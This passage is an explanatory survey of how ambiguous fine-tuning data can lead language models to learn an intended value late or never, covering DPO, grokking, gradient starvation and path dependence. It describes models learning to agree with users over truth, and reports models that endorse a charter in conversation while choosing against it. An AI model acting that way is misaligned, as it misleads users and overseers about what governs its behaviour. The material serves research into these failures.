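# When fine-tuning data fits more than one value: whether models adopt the intended one early, late or never

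## What ambiguous fine-tuning data is, and how early, late and never are told apart

Fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a general-purpose language model into an assistant with particular habits of answering. Developers supply examples of good behaviour and adjust the model until it reproduces them. But the examples can fit more than one value. Accurate, reassuring answers, for instance, fit both a model that puts accuracy first and one that puts reassurance first. These two models behave alike on everything in the training set, but may answer differently when a user is wrong about something.

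Which value the model adopts, and when, is an empirical question. It may adopt the intended value as soon as it has learned the examples, or it may first learn something shallower and switch later or never. Telling these cases apart requires some training terminology and a kind of test that ordinary training does not include.

### From pretraining to preference tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they trained the model to imitate demonstrations, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and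 then tuned the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly.

The imitation step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each demonstrated response, averaged over the examples. Lowering it means making the demonstrated responses more probable. The formula has no term for why a response was good.

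Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen one ($y_w$) and a rejected one ($y_l$). In the InstructGPT approach a reward model learns from such pairs to give any response a score $r(x,y)$, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), and the aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

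The objective is to maximize the average score of the model's responses minus a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. The best possible solution to the objective above has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log ratio between the tuned model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss, which needs only the pairs and the two models. Write $\rho(y)$ for the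 log ratio of a response $y$: its probability under the tuned model, divided by its probability under the reference model, with the logarithm taken of the result. Then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on this objective widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the reference model, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO and DPO with another variant, SimPO, which drops the reference model and trains the model to favor the chosen response by a set margin.

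Two training settings matter for what follows. Weight decay penalises large parameters, so among solutions that fit the data, training favours those with small weights. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Some experiments use LoRA for only part of the training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) updated every weight while training on background documents, then switched to LoRA for the task examples.

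### Data that fits two values

Suppose a developer wants an honest model and collects 1,000 conversations in which a user states a belief and asks whether it is right. In one, the user writes that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and the demonstrated reply confirms it. If all 1,000 users happen to be right, "say what is true" and "agree with the user" lead to the same reply in every conversation. Preference pairs from these conversations would not distinguish the two rules either, because the chosen reply confirms a true belief and the rejected one denies it, so the chosen reply is better under both rules.

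A test could use 100 new conversations in which the user is wrong, for example in thinking that the Danube flows into the Adriatic. An honest model would correct the user, while a model that is merely agreeable would say yes. A model that corrects 97 of the 100 users has adopted the intended generalization, and a model that corrects 4 has adopted the surface one.

Let $g$ be the intended generalization and $h$ a surface generalization, each a rule that assigns a response to every prompt. Training data are ambiguous between them when $g(x) = h(x)$ for every training prompt $x$, but $g(x') \neq h(x')$ for some prompts $x'$ outside the training set. A set of such $x'$ is a disambiguating test. If a few of them are added to the training data with the intended answers, they are disambiguating examples.

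All data are strictly ambiguous, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Which Features Matter*. A learner's preference among those rules is its inductive bias, which pretraining can change. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one a training run reaches depends on inductive bias and chance. The ambiguity matters in practice only when two rules that fit the data are both easy to learn and people care about the difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where a preference for cream cheese over Brie fits both a liking for affordable things and a liking for American ones.

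Researchers score disambiguating tests in different ways. Warstadt's group used a correlation that runs from 1 (always the linguistic rule they hoped for) through 0 (neither) to −1 (always the surface rule). Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, simply take the share of test choices that follow the value. They show a model a series of choices by a user who always picks, for instance, avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language, and then ask the model to predict the user's pick once the styles have changed places. With $K$ test choices the score is

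$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{choice } i \text{ follows the value}\right]$$

Nine models averaged 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The examples were in the prompt and no weights changed, so the figure measures how models extrapolate from a user's choices. It is weak evidence about what fine-tuning on the same choices would do.

A disambiguating test also needs to check ability. A model that does not know where the Danube ends may say yes to the Adriatic out of ignorance, so its reply would not be evidence about its honesty. The example handles this by asking each factual question neutrally first and dropping the ones the model gets wrong. Warstadt's group similarly used unambiguous tasks to check that a model could learn each feature before testing which one it favoured. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction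 between an agent that loses its skill in a new setting and one that keeps the skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

### Five outcomes

An epoch is one pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some step in training, which researchers can test later. A seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Repeating a run with other seeds shows whether its result was luck.

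Whether a run counts as early, late or never depends on when the model fits the training data and when it starts to pass the disambiguating test consistently. The model has fitted the data at, say, the first checkpoint where it reproduces 99% of the demonstrated replies. It passes the test consistently from, say, the first checkpoint where at least 90 of the 100 test answers are honest both then and at every later checkpoint. The table gives invented scores for five runs on the 1,000 conversations. With ten conversations per step, an epoch takes 100 steps, and every run has fitted its training data by step 200.

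| Outcome | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 95 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Late | 30 | 6 | 5 | 40 | 96 |
| Never | 35 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Stable mixture | 45 | 52 | 55 | 54 | 53 |
| Oscillation | 50 | 80 | 20 | 85 | 35 |

*Honest answers out of 100 on the disambiguating test (invented figures).*

Early means that the two moments coincide. Late means that the test result switches only after a gap, a pattern called delayed generalization or grokking. Never means that the model still follows the surface rule when the run ends, so a later switch remains possible. The late run in the table would have counted as never if it had stopped at step 400. A late switch can also look early if the gap is shorter than the interval between two checkpoints.

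A stable mixture is a score that settles in the middle. Shah's group found one in a simple game, Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. The agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it didn't always put shields first. In the honesty example, we can't tell from a score of 53 alone whether a model corrects users about geography and flatters them about their health, or wavers on every question.

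Oscillation is a score that keeps moving between the rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, saw it in small models that they trained from scratch on sentences fitting two grammar rules. They measure it by total variation, the average absolute change in test accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}\right|$$

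Averaged over the four intervals in the table, the change is about 51 points for the oscillating run, 29 for the late run and 3 for the mixture. The late run's average is high because, with so few checkpoints, a single clean switch looks unstable too. A steady climb can add at most 100 points to the sum however many checkpoints there are, so its average shrinks as checkpoints become more frequent. Qin's group tested every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps, which is frequent enough to avoid this problem. Small changes may also be noise, since with 100 test questions a score near 50 has a standard error of 5 points from sampling alone.

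Averages over seeds can mislead in a similar way. If five seeds score 98 and five score 2, the average is 50, though no single model is a mixture. The number of seeds varies widely between experiments. Qin's group used 50 for each condition, Li's group used four in the cheese experiment, and Baines's group mostly used one.

### Why the training curves look the same

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.98 to the demonstrated reply in each of the 1,000 conversations. Its SFT loss is then −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, whether it has learned honesty or agreeableness. The loss will also be about 0.02 on two hundred further conversations with users who are right. A low loss therefore shows that the model has learned to produce the replies, but not which rule it uses.

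D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a general property of machine learning. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, then determine which one it returns. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, they found that changing such details did not affect ordinary test scores but altered behaviour on stress tests, which are evaluations that probe one specific property. Without further assumptions, validation on familiar data is therefore an unreliable way to choose the model that will behave best on unfamiliar data (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022).

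In the grammar experiments, scores on ambiguous sentences gave no indication of which rule a model had learned. Every run by Qin's group reached 100% on held-out ambiguous sentences, but on sentences where the two rules disagree, the stable runs in their mixed-data experiments finished at either 100% or 0%.

If 20 of the 1,000 conversations are replaced with disambiguating examples, in which the user is wrong and the demonstrated reply says so, a model that still agrees with everyone has a higher loss. It gives each of those replies a probability of about 0.02, which raises its average loss to roughly 0.10, nearly five times that of an honest model. Training can then lower the loss by changing the model's rule or by making it memorize the 20 exceptions.

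Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the argument precise for reinforcement learning. They call a training situation non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so the situation provides no signal against the proxy. They also prove that when distinguishing situations are rare enough, some policy that follows the proxy throughout is still approximately optimal in training. This shows that the failure is possible, but not which policy a real training run would find, because the proof deliberately does not model inductive bias.

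### Expressed values and governing values

The conclusions we can draw from any of these tests also depend on whether it measures the values a model expresses or the values that govern its behaviour. A model expresses a value when its answers endorse it. A value governs the model's behaviour when it accounts for the model's choices in new settings, including those where following it means giving something up. Bhatia's group measures expression, because they estimate a model's latent values by averaging its stances, the positions it takes in its replies, over many questions.

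A model can endorse a value in conversation without acting on it. Baines's group first trained models on documents about dispatchers who assign trading crews to voyages according to a charter of fairness rules. They then fine-tuned one model on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. In test cases where charter and price disagreed, this model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. A second model, fine-tuned with 164 of the assignments (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheaper crew, chose the charter's crew 13% of the time. Yet in conversation the two models discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates. In a related experiment, a reasoning model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. The setting is artificial, but the comparison is clean, because both models were asked the same chat questions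 and their fine-tuning differed in 2% of the examples.

Surveys of finished models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and thousands of everyday dilemmas. The correlation between the values the models reported and those their choices reflected was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for human participants, so the gap is not unique to models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap persists when models reason explicitly before they act. But some of it may come from how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer neutrally about their abstract values substantially raised the agreement with their forced choices, while letting them stay neutral in the concrete scenarios reduced it to zero or below.

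So when the data is ambiguous, a test of which value the model adopted has to consist of choices. Asking the model from the honesty example whether it values honesty wouldn't show whether it does, because a model that agrees with every user would also say yes.

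## Theory: why a model might switch late, or never

Further training sometimes changes the rule a model follows even after the model has fitted its training data. It isn't obvious why, since the loss is already close to zero. In 2021, researchers teaching arithmetic to small networks noticed that a network could answer every training question correctly but fail on nearly all new ones, then learn to answer those too after much more training. Theories of this effect, called grokking, give the most detailed account of how a model could switch late. Separate theories explain why a model might never switch. Both sets of theories came from studying tasks much simpler than honesty, and some of their conclusions don't apply to values.

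### How weight decay can produce a late switch

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the loss that the network minimizes:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the same averaged negative log probability as in the SFT loss. The second is weight decay, with strength $\alpha$. A network gives each possible answer a number, called its logit, and the correct answer becomes more probable as its logit rises further above the others. Even after the network gets every training question right, it can lower the first term by scaling up its logits. That usually takes larger parameters, which raises the second term. Training settles where scaling up the logits further would raise the second term as much as it lowers the first.

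Suppose the network contains two mechanisms, or circuits, that both give the right answers on the training data, one by memorizing them and the other by computing them. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. If training strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the inefficient one, the training answers stay the same and the weight penalty falls. So the total loss can keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%, and the network's answers to new questions change as the efficient circuit takes over.

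For this change to arrive late, three conditions are enough:

1. One circuit generalizes to new cases, and another fits the training data equally well but does not generalize.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

Varma's group checked this with a simulation in which training could only adjust the strength of two ready-made circuits, one that generalized and one that memorized. In the first run, the generalizing circuit had half the parameter penalty of the memorizing one but a much slower start, and the switch came late. The generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then took over. When its penalty was instead twice that of the memorizing circuit, it never grew, so the switch never came. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the model generalized early, and its performance on new cases improved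 together with its performance on the training data.

They also worked out where such a run ends. Let $P_i$ be the size of the parameters that circuit $i$ needs at unit strength, and let $\kappa$ describe how fast a network's outputs grow when all its parameters are scaled up (in a simple network, $\kappa$ is the number of layers). If the circuits give identical logits on the training data and $\kappa$ is below 2, the loss is lowest when the strengths satisfy

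$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent −3, so a circuit that needs half the parameter norm to produce the same output ends up eight times as strong. When $\kappa$ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. The strength of the weight decay, $\alpha$, does not appear in the formula.

### Critical dataset size

For a small enough dataset, memorizing the answers probably doesn't require larger parameters than computing them with a rule. But each new training example is one more answer to store, so the memorizing circuit needs larger parameters to keep its logits at the same level. A circuit that computes the answers already gets the new example right and needs no change. The critical dataset size is the point at which the two circuits need equally large parameters. Varma's group expect grokking well above this size,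 and well below it they expect the network to go on memorizing however long it trains.

Changing the strength of weight decay should not move this point. Weight decay penalizes both circuits at the same rate $\alpha$ per unit of squared parameter size, so $\alpha$ cancels when we compare them. Weaker weight decay does slow the change from one circuit to the other, because the penalty drives that change.

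To test the theory, the group trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. They first measured separately how large the parameters had to be to memorize answers and to compute them by a rule. To get networks that could only memorize, they assigned random answers, which left no rule to find. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the known trigonometric method for this task did not.

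Varma's group predicted that a network that has already generalized will lose its general rule if it then trains on a subset of the same data below the critical size, because memorizing is more efficient with so few examples. They call this ungrokking. To test it, they trained networks to 100% accuracy on the full dataset and then continued training on subsets of different sizes. Below a sharp threshold, accuracy on the omitted questions fell to nearly zero, even though nothing in the smaller datasets contradicted the general rule. As predicted, the threshold was almost exactly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

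Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theory allows either one to dominate or the two to blend. A blend would produce a late rise to intermediate accuracy, called semi-grokking. The group looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of twenty dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and found at least six clear cases. Semi-grokking therefore does happen, though it seems hard to produce. Other runs only passed through an intermediate stage. One, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million epochs before rising to 100%, so it would have looked like a stable blend if training had stopped earlier.

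The theory has some gaps. Networks sometimes grok without any weight decay, though more slowly. Varma's group suspect that gradient descent itself favors small-weight solutions, which would have the same effect, but they did not show this. The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. From random weights, one run reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The group concede that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

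*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) offers a rival explanation of the threshold. It defines the critical size as the least data that determines the right internal representation. In the paper's simplest model, each number is a point, and the network generalizes when the points for 0, 1, 2 and so on are evenly spaced along a line. Two training sums with the same total, such as 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, constrain where the points can lie. With less than about 40% of the possible sums, the constraints usually leave some points free to move, and the network does not generalize. Varma and colleagues object that this cannot explain semi-grokking. For ambiguous data, though, Liu's account is a more useful starting point, because it depends on whether the examples determine the rule at all.

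### A proof that the delay can be as long as one likes

Until recently these accounts rested on simulations and experiments. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has $m$ adjustable weights and learns from $n$ examples, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. The correct answers come from a "teacher", a model of the same form with fixed weights $\theta^*$.

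The delay in this setting comes from the slowness of weight decay. The $n$ examples constrain at most $n$ directions in the space of weights, and gradient descent quickly corrects errors in those directions. The data have no effect in the other directions, so the components of the random starting weights there remain and worsen predictions on new inputs until weight decay removes them. Each step only multiplies these components by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay.

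Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is still at least $\epsilon$, and $t_2$ the first step at which the error on new inputs is no more than $c$. Given enough examples, many more weights than examples and small enough weight decay, with high probability

$$t_1 \le \frac{n}{2\eta\mu}\,\ln\frac{6b^2\|\theta^{(0)}\|^2}{\epsilon}$$

$$t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\left[\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{c}{s}}+\|\theta^*\|\right)^{-2}\right]$$

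Here $\theta^{(0)}$ denotes the starting weights, $\nu^2$ is their variance, and $b$ is the largest possible size of an input's features. The quantities $\mu$ and $s$ measure how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, $\mu$ over the training examples (leaving out directions with no variation) and $s$ over all possible inputs. Only the bound on $t_2$ depends on $\lambda$, so halving the weight decay doubles the guaranteed wait for generalization but leaves the bound on fitting the training data unchanged. The proof also shows that the error on new inputs eventually becomes small.

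The delay before a network generalizes depends heavily on tuning. The experiments used 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1, weight decay of 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01. With these settings, a sharper version of the bounds, for normally distributed inputs, puts fitting the training data within about 1,500 steps and generalization no earlier than about step 12,000. With weight decay ten times stronger, the earliest step for generalization drops to about 1,200, so the bounds no longer guarantee any delay. Smaller starting weights also shorten the delay. Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and that developers can avoid it without changing the architecture or the learning algorithm. Liu's group had reached a similar view from experiments in which better choices of learning rate and weight decay removed the delay.

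Transformers show a related effect of weight decay. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained models of three sizes from scratch on a small addition task, with twelve seeds per setting and a limit of 15,000 epochs. With weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, every run generalized. With 0.01, ten of twelve runs generalized at 12,000 parameters, but one of twelve did at 50 million. Ootani suggests that many of the failed runs were too slow to generalize within the limit, which would make them cases of late generalization rather than none.

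### Why more ambiguous data leaves the odds unchanged

In the arithmetic experiments, the training data could favour one solution because there were enough examples to make memorizing expensive. Perfectly ambiguous data is different, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let $g$ be the intended generalization, $h$ the surface one, and $D$ a set of $N$ training examples. Then

$$\frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(g)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, h)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, g)}$$

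The left side is the odds of $h$ against $g$ after seeing the data. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by one factor for each example, which compares how well the two rules predicted that example. When the data are ambiguous, both rules predict every example equally well, so every factor is 1.

In the honesty example, suppose "agree with the user" starts out favoured over "say what is true" by 9 to 1. The odds are still 9 to 1 after 1,000 conversations in which the user is right, and after a million. If the odds describe what happens across training runs, about one run in ten adopts honesty, and collecting more of the same data does not raise that share.

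The prior odds represent the learner's inductive bias, which for a fine-tuned model reflects everything it learned in pretraining. A developer who cannot make the data less ambiguous can still try to change those odds.

Suppose the data also includes one conversation in which the user is wrong and the demonstrated reply says so. As in the earlier example, the honest rule gives this reply a probability of 0.98 and the agreeable rule gives it 0.02. This conversation favours honesty by a factor of 49, so the odds change from 9 to 1 against honesty to 49 to 9 in its favour, which is a probability of about 84%. A second such conversation raises the probability to 99.6%.

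This is too optimistic, because it leaves out a third rule: agree with the user except in the cases seen in training. That rule fits the disambiguating examples as well as honesty does. Suppose each memorized exception halves the rule's prior probability. With $k$ exceptions, the odds of this rule against honesty are $9 \times (1/2)^k$ to 1, so honesty becomes the more likely rule at the fourth example. If each exception makes the rule only 10% less likely, that takes 21 examples. So there is again something like a critical dataset size, but in this calculation it depends only on the number of disambiguating examples, not on how many ambiguous conversations accompany them.

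Gradient descent does not actually apply Bayes' rule, so the calculation is an idealization. But Ootani's experiments support the point that training cannot extract information the data do not contain. In one experiment, Ootani left out every sum with certain digits in one of the two operand positions, so the training data never showed what those digits meant in that position. Ootani calculated that no method could be expected to exceed 71% accuracy on the test questions with one digit omitted, 43% with two and 14% with three. Across 144 runs, including controls with nothing left out, no model did significantly better than its ceiling, and models with 50 million parameters had no advantage over those with 12,000. All the models started from random weights. A pretrained model might already have learned what the missing digits meant, and it may similarly start fine-tuning with a preference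 between two values.

### Gradient starvation

Bayes' rule doesn't describe the training process, and the process can make a bad starting position worse. For a choice between two answers, let the margin $z$ be the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the other's. The logistic loss and the size of its slope are

$$\ell(z) = \ln(1+e^{-z}), \qquad |\ell'(z)| = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

The slope is the error signal, and it multiplies the update that an example makes to every parameter. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, some 75 times smaller, regardless of which feature produced the margin. If the model reaches a margin of 5 by detecting what the user believes, further training on that example will teach it almost nothing about what is true. The SFT loss works similarly. Its error signal on the correct token is one minus the token's probability, so at a probability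 of 0.98 it is 0.02.

Suppose a toy model has two features, a surface one and an intended one, that always agree in training, but the surface feature is three times as large in the model's internal representation. If both weights start at zero, the surface feature's weight grows three times as fast. Each feature contributes its weight times its size to the margin, so the surface feature supplies nine tenths of the total. At a margin of 5, the surface feature provides 4.5 and the intended one 0.5. When a test makes the two features disagree, the intended answer trails by 4, and the model gives it a probability of 1.8%. If training continues until the margin is 10, that probability falls to 0.03%. Weight decay does not help, because the smallest weights that produce any given margin have the same nine-to-one split.

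Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, equally reliable one. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if 10% of the examples have the second feature and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network can be at most 72% confident about an example that has only the second feature. They also brightened the dog pictures and darkened the cat pictures in an image dataset, so that a network could classify them by brightness alone and ignore features such as whiskers and ears. A network trained on these pictures scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

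*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proved a more general result. In a simplified network with two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. In a small example, a network separated two classes of points on a plane along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. None of longer training, weight decay or a different optimizer changed this.

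Penalising the size of the logits instead of the weights did help. It keeps margins smaller, so the error signal fades more slowly. The group tested this on handwritten digits, coloured so that colour predicted the label in training and the opposite label at test. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum that label noise allowed. However, the group tuned the method using the test setting, and colour and label disagreed in many training images. The result is therefore only weak evidence about perfectly ambiguous data.

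Starvation favours whichever feature the model learns first or represents most strongly, so it can also favour the right rule. If that feature is honesty, flattery gets little error signal. Starvation slows learning without stopping it completely, since the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, but in practice a slow enough change looks the same as none. The stronger feature is not necessarily the more reliable one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* lists many cases in which networks relied on one feature over another that was equally or more predictive.

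### What carries over to values

Grokking theory compares a rule with a lookup table. "Say what is true" and "agree with the user" are both rules, and neither needs extra storage when a new conversation fits it. If two sets of weights, $\theta_g$ and $\theta_h$, fit the data equally well, their total losses differ by

$$L(\theta_g) - L(\theta_h) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\|\theta_g\|^2 - \|\theta_h\|^2\right)$$

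The number of examples does not appear in the comparison between the two values, so the argument for a critical dataset size gives no reason to expect that adding ambiguous examples will favour the intended value.

A late switch to honesty is still possible if honesty needs smaller weights than agreeableness but takes longer to learn. All three of Varma's conditions would then hold, and weight decay could eventually move the model to honesty. Small language models do sometimes shift late from one grammar rule to another, so a late switch does not require the model to start with a lookup table. But if honesty needs larger weights than agreeableness, weight decay works against it, and a model that began honest could drift towards agreeableness.

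Nobody knows in general which of two values incurs the smaller regularization penalty in a pretrained model. The answer probably depends on what the model has already learned, since a value that can reuse existing circuits needs fewer new ones. It may also depend on the training method. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the size of all the weights. In LoRA fine-tuning, it usually penalizes only the learned change to the weights, which favors the value closer to the starting model. A KL penalty instead applies to changes in the model's outputs, so it is the same for both values on prompts where they give the same reply.

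The ridge regression proof is also limited because it guarantees low error only on new inputs from the same source as the training inputs. In the honesty example, these would be more conversations with users who are right, which an agreeable model already handles perfectly. A disambiguating test uses different conversations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A switch between values may be gradual. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp transition in arithmetic to the model having only two ways to do the task, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. They expect realistic models to contain many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Values seem likely to fit this description, since a model can be honest about geography well before it is honest about a user's business plan. Fine-tuning may also end before a switch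 happens. It often lasts only a few epochs, whereas the median run with 50 million parameters took 2,300 epochs on the easiest version of one of Ootani's tasks.

### The dispute over path dependence

If starvation dominates, what a model learns first decides what it ends up with, but early training matters much less if grokking dominates, because a better circuit eventually replaces the first one. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. It lists early features that "kill gradients" as a possible cause of high path dependence, and grokking-like transitions that wipe out early circuits as a possible cause of low path dependence.

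The degree of path dependence affects what developers can usefully do. If it is high, a developer who finds an honest model halfway through training can expect it to stay honest, and a few well-chosen examples early on could have a lasting effect. But two companies following nearly the same recipe might get models with different values. If path dependence is low, their models would be similar, and a check at the halfway point would be much less useful, because a late transition could still change the model's values. Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a side. They also pointed out that "path dependence" covers several separate questions, such as whether seeds agree and whether mid-training tests predict the final model, which may have different answers.

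One reader expected "basically no path dependence" in most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another gave the counterexample of a small network trained for only about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. It learned a different boundary between two classes from a network trained without the penalty, and kept that boundary for at least 5,000 more steps after the penalty was removed. The first reader accepted that a deliberate intervention like this could work but did not want to call it path dependence, because random variation would almost never produce the same effect. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about the definition. Deliberate interventions are the more relevant case for ambiguous fine-tuning data, because developers choose what a model sees first.

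In 2022, Quintin Pope reviewed sixteen papers on the inductive biases of gradient descent, but has since come to doubt that grokking is a good way to study these biases. In Pope's view, grokking is a by-product of moderately bad training setups, in which the network memorizes first and weak regularization eventually corrects this. A well-tuned run would generalize at once, so results about grokking may be of little use for understanding carefully trained models. Pope also objects that memorization is a degenerate case because it doesn't generalize at all, while the practical question is which of several real generalizations a model will learn.

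Work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this and indicates that the length of the delay depends partly on design choices. Xu's proof shows that, in at least one setting, training conditions cause the delay and tuning can remove it. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) found that how fast transformers grok depends strongly on the placement of layer normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal signals.

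Ootani, however, provides some evidence that tuning may not always remove the delay, and that larger models can have more trouble generalizing than smaller ones. In one set of tasks, the two numbers in a sum used different codes for the same digits. At one level of mismatch, seven of twelve runs generalized within the training limit at 12,000 parameters, two of twelve at one million and none at 50 million. For the largest model, two lower learning rates and a run three times as long each produced at most one success in twelve. With matching codes, the same model generalized in every run. But these were tiny addition tasks, so they don't answer Pope's objection about memorization.

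Ootani's results also suggest why the dispute has been hard to settle. In earlier experiments, changing only how the hardware rounded numbers switched 16 to 19% of seeds between generalizing and not generalizing, but the overall share of runs that generalized stayed about the same. Training was therefore path-dependent if the term refers to what individual models learn, but not if it refers to the mix of outcomes across runs. The first definition is the relevant one for a developer who releases a single model.

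## Experiments with sentences that fit two grammar rules

Grokking research mostly compares a rule with a lookup table, which is why Quintin Pope doubted that it applies to a choice between two real generalizations. In grammar experiments, researchers study that choice by training a model on sentences that fit two rules, each of which gives an answer for every possible sentence, and then testing it on sentences where the rules disagree. They know both rules exactly, so they can score answers without using judgement, whereas people can disagree about whether a reply was honest.

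### Two ways to form a question

In the question formation task, a model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *does*, to the front. English moves the auxiliary of the main clause. This rule is hierarchical because finding the main clause requires knowing how the clauses nest. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary. In the tense inflection task, the model puts a past-tense sentence into the present and chooses a singular or plural verb. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun before it.

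| Task | Ambiguous sentence | Disambiguating sentence | Hierarchical answer | Linear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
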